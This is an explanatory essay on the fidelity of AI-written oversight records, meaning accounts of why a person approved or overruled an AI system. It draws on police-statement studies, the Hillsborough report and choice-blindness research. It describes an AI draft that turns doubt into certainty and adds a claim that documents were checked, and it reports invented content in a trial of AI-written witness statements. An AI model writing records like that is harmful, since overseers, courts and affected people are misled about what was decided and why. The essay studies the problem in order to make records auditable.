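# How faithful AI-written records of human decisions are, and how to make them auditable

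## What an oversight record is and what it must get right

An oversight record is a written account of what a responsible person decided and why, which an organisation keeps so that others can review the decision. Such records matter more now that AI systems recommend or make decisions about benefits, jobs, visas and medical treatment, because the usual safeguard is a person who can approve, overrule or stop what the system proposes. The *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), from the Global Privacy Assembly of privacy regulators, advises organisations to make overseers document their decisions, especially when they reject the system's output. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the European Union's own institutions,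 includes an item on recording and analysing every override.

Writing down the reasons for a decision takes time, and a language model (an AI that produces text) can do it from a recording or a few notes. The more closely the record follows what the person thought and said, the more a later reader can rely on it.

### A caseworker overrules a system

Take an invented case. A system at a benefits office recommends stopping a man's housing benefit. It has found two payments into his bank account that look like undeclared income, and he missed an appointment. The caseworker in charge of his claim reads the recommendation, rejects it and says why into a microphone:

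> I'm not stopping this one. The main thing is the missed appointment. He was in hospital that week, his daughter rang to tell us, and I don't think the system has that. The two payments it's counting as income are from his sister. He says they're a loan, and they probably are, but I haven't seen anything in writing. I did think about suspending him for a month until he sends something in, but he'd fall behind on the rent, so no. Keep paying, and I'll look again in six weeks.

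A language model turns the recording into a draft for the file:

> The caseworker reviewed the recommendation to stop housing benefit and rejected it. Documents on file confirm that the two payments are a loan from the claimant's sister. The claimant also missed an appointment because he was in hospital. He has otherwise complied with all requirements. Payment will continue, with a review in six weeks.

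The draft reads better than the speech and gets the outcome right, but it contains several errors. Classifying these errors requires distinguishing what led the caseworker to her decision, what she said, and what the file contains.

Her actual reasons may be hard to discover, because people have imperfect access to their own reasons. Perhaps the last claimant she cut off lost his flat, and that memory influenced her more than the hospital stay. A decision-maker's *account* is whatever she said or wrote about her reasons before any draft existed. *Fidelity* is how closely the record matches that account. A record can have high fidelity even if the account is false or the decision is wrong.

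Suppose the daughter mixed up her dates, and the man went into hospital a week after the appointment. A faithful record would repeat the mistake, and it should, because a supervisor who later compares the dates can then see what the caseworker got wrong. Or suppose a signed loan agreement has been in the file all along and the caseworker never opened it. Then the sentence about documents is true and the decision is sound, but the record is still unfaithful because it credits her with evidence she never looked at. Anyone who used it to judge her work would be misled in her favour.

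Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, similarly separates a record's fidelity from the merits of the decision, but defines fidelity more broadly, requiring whatever the record states about the decision to be true, including the grounds on which the deciding authority really acted. This definition covers what the caseworker thought as well as what she said. The narrower one is more practical because a reader can check a record against a recording, but not against the caseworker's thoughts.

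Brandes also tested how many defects software can find from the record alone. On 164 variants of three made-up records, each with one planted defect, a standard format check caught every variant that lacked a required field and none of the others. It even passed a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were blank. Because Brandes wrote the records and planted the defects, the results don't estimate error rates in a real office. But the caseworker's draft shows the same limit, since a reader can't tell that she had seen no documents without going back to the recording.

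### Four kinds of error

*From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared recorded police interviews of British witnesses and victims against the statements officers wrote from them. It sorted the mismatches into omissions, distortions, contradictions and intrusions. The caseworker's draft has at least one of each type of error.

| Error | Meaning | In the caseworker's account | In the draft |
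|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something in the account is missing from the record | She considered a month's suspension and rejected it because of the rent | Nothing |
| Distortion | Something in the account appears incorrectly in the record | The payments are "probably" a loan | The payments "are a loan" |
| Contradiction | The record directly denies something in the account | "I haven't seen anything in writing" | "documents on file confirm this" |
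| Intrusion | The record contains something the account never did | Nothing about his general conduct | "He has otherwise complied with all requirements" |

Milne and colleagues kept a separate category for facts the writer already knew, such as a witness's address. It makes sense to do the same here, so that a claim number or date in the record doesn't count as an intrusion just because the caseworker didn't read it out.

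The borders between the categories are not always clear. When one witness spoke of a "few of the lads", the officer wrote "gang of youths", which Milne and colleagues class as a distortion. Another witness couldn't hear what people were saying, but the statement has the witness recalling the conversation, which they class as a contradiction. Cases between these two require a coder's judgement. Errors of the same kind can also have very different effects. The intrusions in the police statements included "Brown hair" and "There were no obstructions to my view". Hair colour may or may not matter to a case, but the claim of an unobstructed view makes the evidence stronger than the witness made it. The errors in the caseworker's draft all have a similar effect, making her decision look firmer and better supported than she claimed it was.

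### Why reasons are harder to record than events

A witness statement is mostly about events, such as who carried the television out of the house, which a second witness or a camera might settle. Reasons have features that no second source can supply, and a summary easily loses those features even when it gets every fact right.

A record must give each reason its proper weight. The caseworker put the hospital stay first and called it the main thing, but the draft opens with the loan and adds the hospital stay afterwards with "also". Someone checking only that each detail was included would find the hospital stay there, but a reader of the file would think she overruled the system because of the loan. Her "probably" is as much a part of the reason as the loan, because it explains why she wants another look in six weeks. If the record omits the suspension she turned down, nobody can tell whether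 she considered a milder option. The order of her thinking matters too. If she made up her mind on hearing about the hospital stay and only then went through the payments, the loan is a supporting point she found later and perhaps didn't examine very hard.

Filming the caseworker wouldn't help much, because a camera above her desk would show her reading a screen and then pressing a button. *Law and (rec)order*, a 2020 article on police memory and body-worn cameras, describes a similar problem with police footage, which may not show how an officer perceived the action as it unfolded. The article presents this as one reason to have officers give a statement before they watch their own footage.

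Experts also leave much of their reasoning unspoken unless something makes them say it. For *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) interviewed 45 people and watched 16 hours of consultations during a pilot in the English health service of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Clinicians often found they had to change how they talked for the software to pick up their reasoning. If the caseworker had said only "no, he was in hospital", a faithful record would contain only that line.

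Given the claimant's file and the single word "rejected", a language model could write a respectable paragraph of reasons, but the whole paragraph would be an intrusion. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues more generally that a plausible rationale shows only that the model can produce plausible rationales. Showing that the rationale tracks what produced the decision requires further evidence that would come out differently if the model were merely good at writing plausible accounts. This is a position paper with no experiment, and it concerns models used in research to explain human choices, but the warning also applies to a drafting tool whenever the decision-maker's account is thin.

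### Who reads the record

For six weeks, the caseworker provisionally took a claimant's word that money was a loan. Her supervisor, the most likely reader, would conclude from the draft that she checks documents before accepting such a claim. Taking the claimant's word may be good practice, but the supervisor can't approve of it or object to it without knowing that it happened.

Courts read such records under stricter rules. In the United States, as Brandes summarises the case law, a court reviews an agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. By that logic, an intrusion may harm the office itself by leaving it to defend a reason nobody had, and if the draft omits a real reason, the office may be unable to rely on it later.

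Canada's Federal Court has already reviewed reasons that immigration officers prepared with software. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, discuss its rulings on Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that helps officers organise files and prepare reasons. The immigration department has said that Chinook contains no AI. The court has not objected to the tool itself. In one case, *Safarian*, the officer's notes on a study permit were largely boilerplate that seemed to come from Chinook. The judge held that boilerplate is not automatically improper, but that the court must be able to see that the officer considered the facts and to understand the conclusion. He found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside. A refusal could presumably also be set aside if the officer did consider the facts but the software left them out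 of the written reasons.

The person affected by a decision also reads the record. According to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*, many refused immigration applicants now get the officer's decision note with the refusal letter, sometimes with sensitive parts removed. Applicants know the facts of their own case, so errors can be obvious to them. Powell (2026), in *Immigration Corner*, relays a *Toronto Star* report on Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, whose application for permanent residence Canada refused in February 2026. The refusal letter listed her job duties as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. She had never done such work or described it in her application. The letter also disclosed the use of generative AI. Nobody has publicly established how the wrong duties got into the letter, so the case can't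 count as a measured AI error. The department reopened the file after her lawyer asked for reconsideration. The man in the caseworker's case has less reason to complain because he keeps his benefit. But if a colleague stops it in six weeks, he will want to know why the file mentions documents he never sent.

Regulators tend to start from a single case. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an opinion essay, describes a hypothetical firm that uses AI to rank customer complaints. When asked why one safety complaint got a low priority, the firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no record linking the system's recommendation to what any person did about it. An inaccurate record is arguably worse for the regulator than no record, because a missing record at least prompts further questions.

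Then there are the people who improve the AI system, for whom every override is a clue to a fault. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, argue that the clue is useless without the reason. They sort clinicians' overrides of AI recommendations into five types, each with its own remedy:

- The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't. The system needs more information.
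- Both have the same information and the clinician disagrees. The system's idea of a good recommendation needs to change.
- The clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools to act now. Developers should leave the case out of the training data on preferences.
- A local protocol takes precedence. The system needs to know the protocol.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. The clinician may need support, and the recommendation should stand.

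In their example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start a heart drug because they doubt their own skill with it. A system that learned only from the count would stop recommending a good drug. The scheme comes from a company, Altitude, which is still testing its predictions, but the same reasoning applies to the caseworker. Her main reason was a phone call the system had no access to, so the remedy is to give it the phone log. An engineer working from the draft would instead change how the system treats money from relatives, and next month the system would recommend stopping someone else's benefit over an appointment they missed while in hospital.

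### Whether the review was real

The draft begins, "The caseworker reviewed the recommendation". The wording would have been the same if she had glanced at the screen for two seconds and clicked. Adé's refusal letter included a stronger assurance that a human officer had verified all the generated content. Her lawyer asked how anyone could have read that job description and believed it matched his client.

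Organisations can misjudge in good faith whether a person made a decision. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report by the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the ICO, looks at employers who use software to score job applicants. Most believed their managers were making the decisions, but the evidence the regulator saw suggested otherwise. In its case study, a manager trained to review every score concentrates on the candidates the tool marks green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. A log of that manager's work would show a human decision on every red candidate, but the regulator treats those rejections as solely automated.

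In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum that does not represent the Commission's views, Phiri (2026) distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from demonstrating what it looked like at the moment of decision. Phiri writes that many organisations can show that a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, but far fewer can show what the clinician saw at the time. One participant adds that some of this exists only at that moment, so nobody can reconstruct it later unless it was captured then.

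A fidelity check can't close this gap, since a faithful record of an empty account is still empty. The account can contain hints, though. In the caseworker's, the best sign that she engaged with the claim is the daughter's phone call, a particular that the system's recommendation did not contain. The draft keeps the hospital and drops the call. A summariser has every reason to trim a detail like that, and with it goes some of the evidence that anyone was paying attention. (A made-up detail would look just as convincing, which is another reason to keep the recording.)

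### The state of direct evidence

No published study appears to have had a language model write up overseers' own reasons for overruling or approving an AI system's output, then counted the omissions, distortions, contradictions and intrusions. Such a study wouldn't need unusual methods. For now, the evidence comes from related fields, each of which differs from the caseworker's situation in important ways.

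The closest evidence comes from medicine. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at one Californian health system who used a tool that drafts notes from conversations with patients. Several described the same problem as in the caseworker example, where the record dropped "probably". One said, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". The comparison holds fairly well in that a diagnosis is a reasoned judgement. But the evidence is clinicians' recollections, without a measured error rate, and the tool was summarising conversations with patients rather than a statement of why someone overruled a machine.

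*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports numbers for a different task, in which models proposed reasons for software design decisions after being given the problem and the decision. The researchers compared the output with arguments that human experts had given. Average recall, the share of the experts' arguments that the models also produced, was above 0.6, and above 0.7 for a set-up using AI agents. That is impressive for guesswork, but a record of the experts' reasons with that recall would leave out up to four in ten on average. Recall also doesn't measure how many reasons the models added that no expert held.

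*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries in financial analysis, cites earlier findings that language models can suppress minority viewpoints when they summarise disagreement, and often leave out the limits on scientific conclusions. An AI-written record might omit a caseworker's doubts and rejected options in the same way, though a one-minute statement leaves much less to cut than a stack of reviews or a journal article. Studies of memory and of interview research address how soon to take down the account and whether people notice mistakes when they check a text about themselves. The police studies are the closest in method, since they compare a recording with the finished text detail by detail. But officers wrote those statements, and the witnesses were mostly describing thefts rather than their own judgement.

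## How much people distort when they write down someone else's account

If an AI draft leaves out a tenth of what a caseworker said, a colleague writing up her words might have left out more. The best evidence on how well people write down someone else's account comes from the police. In many countries, an officer interviews a witness, writes a statement in the first person as if the witness had written it, and asks the witness to sign it. When the interview has also been recorded, researchers can compare the statement with the recording.

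These studies measure what happens when one person writes down another's account. A caseworker who typed her own note might be lazy or self-serving, but there would be no second writer to misunderstand her. The police figures are therefore a baseline for records delegated to a colleague or to software, but an office can't use them to decide whether to delegate.

### Fifteen statements and their tapes

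Milne and colleagues studied 15 interviews with real witnesses and victims in England and Wales. Officers had taped the interviews for a national evaluation published in 2001, and two police forces also supplied the handwritten statements. Ten of the cases were thefts, three were criminal damage, one was an assault and one was a public order incident. A coder looked for each detail from the transcript in the statement and gave it one point in the matching category. The coder also scored any detail in the statement that the witness had never mentioned.

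All 15 statements contained omissions and distortions, 13 had intrusions, and three had contradictions. The share of coded details that matched the interview ranged from 87% in the best statement to 19% (16 of 83) in the worst, where the officer left out 43 details.

Milne and colleagues report each statement separately. The totals and pooled shares below come from adding up their counts and do not appear in the paper.

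| Category | Details | Share of all 3,572 | Lowest and highest share in one statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 2,365 | 66% | 19% to 87% |
| Omission | 520 | 15% | 0.6% to 52% |
| Intrusion | 252 | 7% | 0% to 21% |
| Already known to the officer | 216 | 6% | 1% to 20% |
| Distortion | 209 | 6% | 2% to 19% |
| Contradiction | 10 | 0.3% | 0% to 1.5% |

(The paper's text gives 4.76% as the lowest omission rate and 5% as the highest contradiction rate, but its own counts don't support either figure.)

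By the same calculation, the statements correctly recorded 76% of the details witnesses mentioned (their coverage). Of the statements' content, 85% was something the witness had said or the officer already knew (their support rate).

Pooling gives long statements more weight. One statement contains 105 of the 252 intrusions, and without it the share of intrusions falls from 7% to 5%. Another has only two omissions among 343 details, so anyone checking only for missing information would have ranked it best. But it also has 46 distortions, more than any other statement, and half of the contradictions.

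The percentages give harmless and harmful errors equal weight. One witness said "one of them" was carrying a television, but the officer wrote "they were carrying TV", which implied that the whole group were thieves. Officers left out "I didn't actually see any damage", which a defence lawyer would want to know. They also left out "car was definitely a Metro", where "definitely" would have helped an investigator decide how far to trust the description.

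The coding had categories for people, actions, objects, surroundings, conversation and time, but none for reasons or doubts. Conversation is the category closest to the caseworker's account, since her main reason was based on a phone call. Judging by the averages in the paper, officers left out about a quarter of the details about conversation and about a sixth of the details of every other type. But the interviews contained only about 54 details about conversation in total, so the difference may be due to chance.

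The sample is small and old, and mostly concerns theft, although Milne and colleagues argue that practice has hardly changed since. The officers knew they were being taped, which may have made them more careful. One of the researchers coded all 15 pairs, and an independent coder repeated four. The two agreed on 99.3% of the category totals, but they could have reached the same totals while disagreeing about which details belonged in them. The coding also counts every omission as an error, relevant or not, although a statement isn't meant to be a transcript.

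### Where the details go missing

Omissions are the most common error in other studies too. Milne and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Köhnken, Thürer and Zoberbier in which interviewers wrote a statement immediately after questioning a mock witness. The statements kept about two thirds of the information.

In *A Comparison of US Police Interviewers' Notes with their Subsequent Reports* (Gregory, Compo and colleagues, 2011), thirteen American investigators took notes on a mock witness interview and then wrote reports. Their notes were 98% accurate but omitted 68% of the interview. The investigators carried 94% of the noted information accurately into their reports and added more, presumably from memory, but the reports still missed 40% of the information relevant to the crime. Most of the loss seems to occur when the listener decides what to write down, and careful writing afterwards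 recovers only part of it.

The most favourable figures come from Walsh, Areh and colleagues (2022), in *When law enforcement interview witnesses and write their statements*. Thirty investigators from a small British agency each interviewed someone who had watched a short video of a crime within the previous two hours. The statements they wrote were on average 87% accurate compared with the interviews, counting omissions as errors. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 100%, and only one statement matched its interview completely. Scored in roughly the same way, the 15 statements in the Milne study were about 70% accurate. The mock interviews took place under easier conditions than those in the Milne study. None lasted more than half an hour, most of the witnesses were the investigators' own colleagues, and the investigators had all taken a refresher course the week before.

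Because Walsh and colleagues had the videos, they could check the witnesses as well as the investigators. The witnesses' accounts were 88% accurate, so writing up the interview introduced about as much error as remembering the crime. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because omissions counted as errors for the investigators but not for the witnesses.

Investigators' experience did not correlate with the accuracy of their statements (−0.001), but those whom the researchers rated as competent interviewers wrote more accurate ones. The 20 who asked the witness to report everything, to return mentally to the scene and to draw a sketch averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for the other ten. The methods were not assigned at random, so the investigators who used them may simply have listened more carefully. The variation still matters when testing a drafting tool, because a tool could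 be more accurate than the average investigator but less accurate than a good one.

Some of this spread could reflect the interviews themselves, since some people are easier to write up than others. *Written records of police interrogation* (2011) avoided this problem by giving five Dutch officers the same video of a suspect denying an offence. Although the interrogation was short and simple, the officers produced five quite different records. Jurists then read three of them, and the differences affected how acceptable they found the suspect's story and how fair they thought the interrogation had been.

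Doubt seems especially likely to disappear. Maxwell McLean, an inspector in the West Yorkshire police, compared tapes of 16 witness interviews from 1992 with the written statements. *Police witness interviews 'were flawed'* (Bennetto, 1994) reported that officers missed an average of 14 relevant items per interview, and the Law Gazette gave the range as four to 38. On four occasions the officer wrote down the opposite of what the witness had said, but all 16 witnesses signed. McLean observed that once a witness had answered, "however uncertainly and haltingly", the answer became a fact, much as the caseworker's "probably" disappeared.

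### The missing questions

Witnesses usually give a statement by answering an officer's questions, and their answers depend on what the officer asks. The first-person statement then reads as though the witness talked unprompted. The barristers Heaton-Armstrong and Wolchover, quoted by Milne and colleagues, called it a fiction that most statements are "the product of straight dictation". In the interviews McLean studied, 65% of the questions were leading or invited only a yes or no. The law in England and Wales doesn't require a witness statement to include any of the questions.

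Investigators record their own questions badly even when they set out to record them. In *Accuracy of investigators' verbatim notes of their forensic interviews*, Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2000) compared recordings of 20 Israeli interviews with children, in cases of alleged abuse, with notes that the investigators had described as verbatim. The notes lacked 25% of the relevant details and 57% of the interviewers' own utterances. The wording of a question matters a great deal in these interviews, because a child who volunteers something is more convincing than a child who agrees to it. Yet the investigators correctly matched fewer than half of the details to the type of question that had produced them, and their mistakes made the questions seem more open than they were.

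The same thing could happen to a caseworker. Suppose she rejected the recommendation without explanation, and her supervisor or the software asked, "Was it because he was in hospital?" If she answered yes, a record stating "the main thing is that he was in hospital" would not contradict anything she said, but it would credit her with a reason that someone else had suggested.

In interrogations, the questions left out of the record can be ones that put pressure on the suspect. Malsch (2016), in *Visual and audio recordings of interrogations are important for criminal proceedings*, describes a comparison of 55 Dutch interrogations with the official reports. The reports reproduced about a quarter of the proceedings. A good summary might be that short, and the reports kept 63% of the main questions. But they often left out the suspect's hesitation and did not describe the interrogator's behaviour,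 so suspects seemed much more certain on paper than they had been in the room. Dutch judges told the researchers that recordings were important, but they rarely looked at them. *Reporting on police interrogations* (2018), an article on the same comparison, concludes that such heavy editing may lead to biased or misinformed judgements.

A 2017 experiment by Kassin, Kukucka, Lawson and DeCarlo, summarised in CONCEPT Professional Training's *Examining the (In)accuracy of Police Reporting and Interrogation*, tested how distortions in police reports affect readers. In the first of its two phases, 16 experienced officers each examined a staged theft and interrogated two innocent suspects, while the researchers secretly recorded all 32 sessions. The officers' reports understated how much they had used four tactics: confronting the suspects, playing up the seriousness of the situation, hinting at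 leniency and presenting false evidence.

In the second phase, 96 students received a summary of the case and a version of one session. Those who read an officer's report thought the suspect had been under less pressure than those who read a word-for-word transcript, and they were more likely to judge an innocent suspect guilty. The sessions were brief and nobody faced a real charge, so the size of the effect may differ in police stations. The officers' errors were mainly omissions, so a report can lead readers to the wrong conclusion even if every sentence in it is true.

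Transcripts also leave out information. *Understanding the role of transcription in evidential consistency of police interview records* (Richardson, Hamann and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 recorded interviews from one police force with the official transcripts and found that much of the detail of how people spoke to each other was missing. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people who read a transcript were more likely than people who heard the recording to find the interviewee agitated and uncooperative, and to disbelieve the story. Together with the mock interrogations, this suggests that a transcript is a better basis for judgement than a written-up report, and that a recording is better than a transcript, at least for judging the person who spoke.

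### Why writers change what they heard

An officer taking a statement has to listen, judge what matters, think of the next question and take notes at the same time. Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024), in *Who Said What?*, had participants watch five mock witnesses describe the same crime. Participants who also had to carry out an interviewer's tasks, such as thinking up questions, remembered the accounts less accurately. The experiment also tested whether participants could remember which witness had supplied which detail. An honest officer who confuses witnesses can produce an intrusion by adding a detail such as "brown hair", which may be true, to the statement of a witness who never mentioned it.

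People also tend to remember the gist of a conversation but forget the wording. Milne and colleagues suggest that officers under strain favour details that fit their idea of how a theft or a fight usually goes. When a detail doesn't fit, an officer can write it down anyway, change it to fit, or leave it out.

Ideas about what a good statement looks like are another source of distortion. Lawyers complain that videoed interviews ramble and don't follow the order of events, so a conscientious officer has reason to tidy a written statement. The added sentence "There were no obstructions to my view" probably has a similar origin. Walsh and colleagues explain that officers in England and Wales learn a checklist of eight points that a court will want covered, including how far away the witness stood and whether anything was in the way. In their 30 mock interviews, only four investigators asked about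 four or more of these points. An officer who forgot to ask about obstructions, but knows the statement should cover them, could easily fill the gap by writing that there were none. Similarly, the caseworker's draft includes "He has otherwise complied with all requirements", which reads like the answer to a question on a form, although nobody had asked her that question.

### Rewording and suppression at Hillsborough

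None of these causes requires bad faith. A count of contradictions can't establish that an officer meant to mislead anyone, although Bennetto's article described McLean's contradictions as fabrication. Intent needs separate evidence, and a long British investigation provides an example.

The *New Hillsborough report* (2025) by the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, concerns the 1989 disaster at Sheffield's Hillsborough football stadium, in which 97 people died. South Yorkshire Police, which had policed the match, collected written accounts from its own officers. West Midlands Police, which investigated the disaster, interviewed supporters and wrote up their answers.

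One supporter remembered telling West Midlands officers that he had seen others "drinking cans of Coke", but the officers wrote that he "saw a few Liverpool fans drinking from cans". The police were blaming drunken supporters for the disaster at the time, and the IOPC agreed with him that the change altered the meaning completely. But it rejected most complaints about wording, reasoning that officers commonly rephrase and trim an account to make it easier to follow. Across all the supporters' accounts, it found more than 3,000 comments critical of the police, and every pair of interviewing officers had recorded at least one. The IOPC concluded that some criticism had quite possibly gone unrecorded, but that the officers had not set out to avoid it. That seems reasonable, but the IOPC could count only the criticism that the officers wrote down, because they didn't tape the interviews.

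South Yorkshire Police and its lawyers reviewed its officers' accounts before giving them to the official inquiry, and the IOPC found that they had amended 327, about one in four. In 85 of these, they changed only spelling, grammar or style. Many of the other changes look like ordinary editing when read one at a time, such as a solicitor's suggestion to replace "panic" with "extreme urgency". The force said it aimed to remove opinion and comment, but it did so unevenly. It cut or softened criticism of senior officers and their command in 63 accounts and left such criticism in 49.

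The force removed two subjects every time they came up. Five accounts mentioned that the police had closed, or had plans to close, the tunnel leading to the crowded pens where people died, and the force cut the reference from all five. Eight accounts indicated that the police had some responsibility for watching how full the pens were, and the force cut that from all eight. One inspector had written 200 words about how he used to climb some steps to watch the pens fill up, which the force removed even though it was description rather than opinion. Accepting that they normally did these things would have made it much harder for the police to explain why they hadn't done them that day.

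The IOPC saw this by comparing the amendments with the lawyers' suggestions and with the accounts that nobody had changed. A reader with only one amended account could not have seen any of it. The IOPC judged that there would have been no misconduct case over the amendments themselves, because the force had no duty at the time to volunteer evidence against its own version of events. But it thought one detective would have had a case to answer for putting pressure on the officers who objected.

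### Which of these causes apply to an AI drafter

A language model working from a recording doesn't have to listen and think of questions at the same time, or write from memory two hours later. If mental load explains most of the omissions in police statements, a model should leave out less than an officer, unless someone asks it for a short summary. But the transcript it works from may be inaccurate, and The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* mentions invented content in the first phase of a trial of AI-written witness statements.

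A model can confuse sources much as an officer does. If the software receives the claimant's whole file along with the caseworker's recording, it can list a loan agreement from the file as one of the caseworker's reasons, even if she never mentioned it. The system in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) avoids one version of this problem by writing the draft only from the transcript, without using the incident details the officer types in.

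Expectations and ideas of what makes a good statement probably affect AI-written records too. A model learns from large amounts of text in which decisions tend to come with tidy reasons and supporting documents, and whoever sets it up may then ask for a standard format. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists, among possible police uses of language models, turning an interview transcript into a witness statement in chronological order. The officers in these studies made the same conversion by hand, and a model's version would also hide the questions that were asked. If a model did this with a caseworker's reasons, the record would also lose the order in which she gave them.

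Software has no career to protect, unlike the interrogators who played down how much pressure they had applied, but the office that writes its instructions may have a reputation to protect. South Yorkshire Police needed lawyers, a team of officers and some coercion to amend 327 accounts, and investigators could still find the originals. Instructing a drafting tool to leave out "speculation about system faults" could have the same effect on every record from the first draft onwards. There would then be no earlier version to compare unless the office had kept the recordings.

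## Recording the reasons before the AI writes a draft

An office can check an AI draft only against something that existed before the draft. For the caseworker, that is about a minute of speech recorded just after she decided.

Besides leaving a short note like this, she could think aloud while deciding, fill in a form or answer an interviewer's questions afterwards. The office could also have an AI system infer her reasons from computer logs instead of asking her. Which method is best depends partly on how much people know about their own reasons, which psychologists have disputed for about fifty years.

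### How well people know their own reasons

The best-known sceptical paper is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, picked the best and explained their choice. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

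Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, without consulting any memory of how they decided. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. If they are right, the caseworker's explanation might be no more accurate than a colleague's guess.

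She could even get cause and effect backwards. In another of the studies, students who watched a teacher behave coldly said his accent and appearance had made them dislike him. Students who saw the same man behave warmly mostly found the same accent attractive. The caseworker might say she trusts the claimant because his story about the loan is plausible, when she finds it plausible because she already trusts him.

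The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In some studies the hidden influence was only one of several causes, so participants may have been right that something else mattered more. A 1978 reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's related experiment found clear evidence that people had access to their mental processes.

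*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might not know that the items' position swayed her, but still know that she compared the fabric and settled on the last pair. An oversight record mostly needs to show what the decision-maker looked at, weighed and concluded, which is the kind of thing this shopper knows. An office that wants to find hidden influences, such as a bias against certain claimants, will have to compare many decisions.

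### When a report of reasons is usable

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can reliably report what they were paying attention to if it is still in short-term memory or the question helps them retrieve it. An interviewer should therefore ask soon after a decision, about that particular decision, and about things the person attended to. Questions that go beyond this force people to infer an answer.

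Many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed broke these rules. Researchers asked participants why they had behaved differently from people in another group, how they would have reacted in other circumstances, or how they generally did a task. Participants could not answer the first two questions directly from memory, and they had to generalise to answer the third. By contrast, in one set of card-sorting experiments that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

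Sorting cards is much simpler than deciding whether to stop someone's rent money. Ericsson and Simon also admit that their explanation of the sceptical results was speculative until someone tested it directly. Asking soon after the choice isn't enough either, since Nisbett and Wilson asked some of their questions only seconds later. The shoppers probably never paid attention to position, in which case no interviewer could have helped them recall it.

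The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and how they evaluate things. The caseworker can therefore probably report that she thought about the daughter's phone call and the rent, but her account of how much each influenced her is less reliable.

### Reasons for choices people never made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a Swedish experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked for the reasons behind the choice. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% on the most generous count. The researchers called this failure to notice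 *choice blindness*.

Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as confident and detailed as explanations of real choices. The stockings study could only show an effect across a group, but in this study individuals gave reasons that could not have led to their choice. A few participants, however, gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so some trace of the real choice remained.

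Participants may have noticed but been too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled this out, but Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that silence may explain part of the effect. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI-written answers, and Wu swapped 200 of their choices. They failed to report 91% of the swaps, but 40% of participants showed some awareness, and nine who had reported nothing at the time later described what had happened. Whether people miss a change or notice it and stay silent, an organisation that relies on them to object would have a false reason on file.

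In Wu's task, participants judged what an AI system had written, much as an overseer does. One participant picked an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the same participant praised its "specific and accurate information". But nobody's income depended on these choices, and a caseworker who has spent twenty minutes on a file should be harder to fool.

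Delay seems to make choice blindness worse. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *‘This Is the Person You Selected’*, had people watch filmed crimes, identify the people in them from photographs and then justify their choices, but sometimes swapped the chosen photograph for another. When participants saw the swapped photograph immediately, 32–35% didn't object at the time, but at most 6% were still unaware by the end. After 48 hours, the figures were 68% and 39%.

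Sagana and colleagues also describe a real case in which a witness said "I think it's number six" and the official wrote down seven, the suspect's number. The official read the sentence back, and neither the witness nor the solicitor present objected. The defendant's solicitor discovered the mistake two years later when reviewing the tapes.

### Five ways to get an account

The costs in this table are rough estimates, not measurements.

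| Method | Cost | What it captures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note on deciding | About a minute | The main reason, in the person's own words | Leaves out rejected options and doubts |
| Thinking aloud | Slows the whole decision; someone must transcribe it | The order of thoughts, including abandoned ones | People go quiet when the work gets hard |
| Structured form | A few minutes | The same points for every case | People fill boxes with reasons they didn't have |
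| Interview afterwards | Ten minutes or more, plus an interviewer or software | Detail, and clarification of vague answers | Memory fades and questions suggest answers |
| Inference from logs | None for the decision-maker | What was on screen, and when | Produces a guess about reasons |

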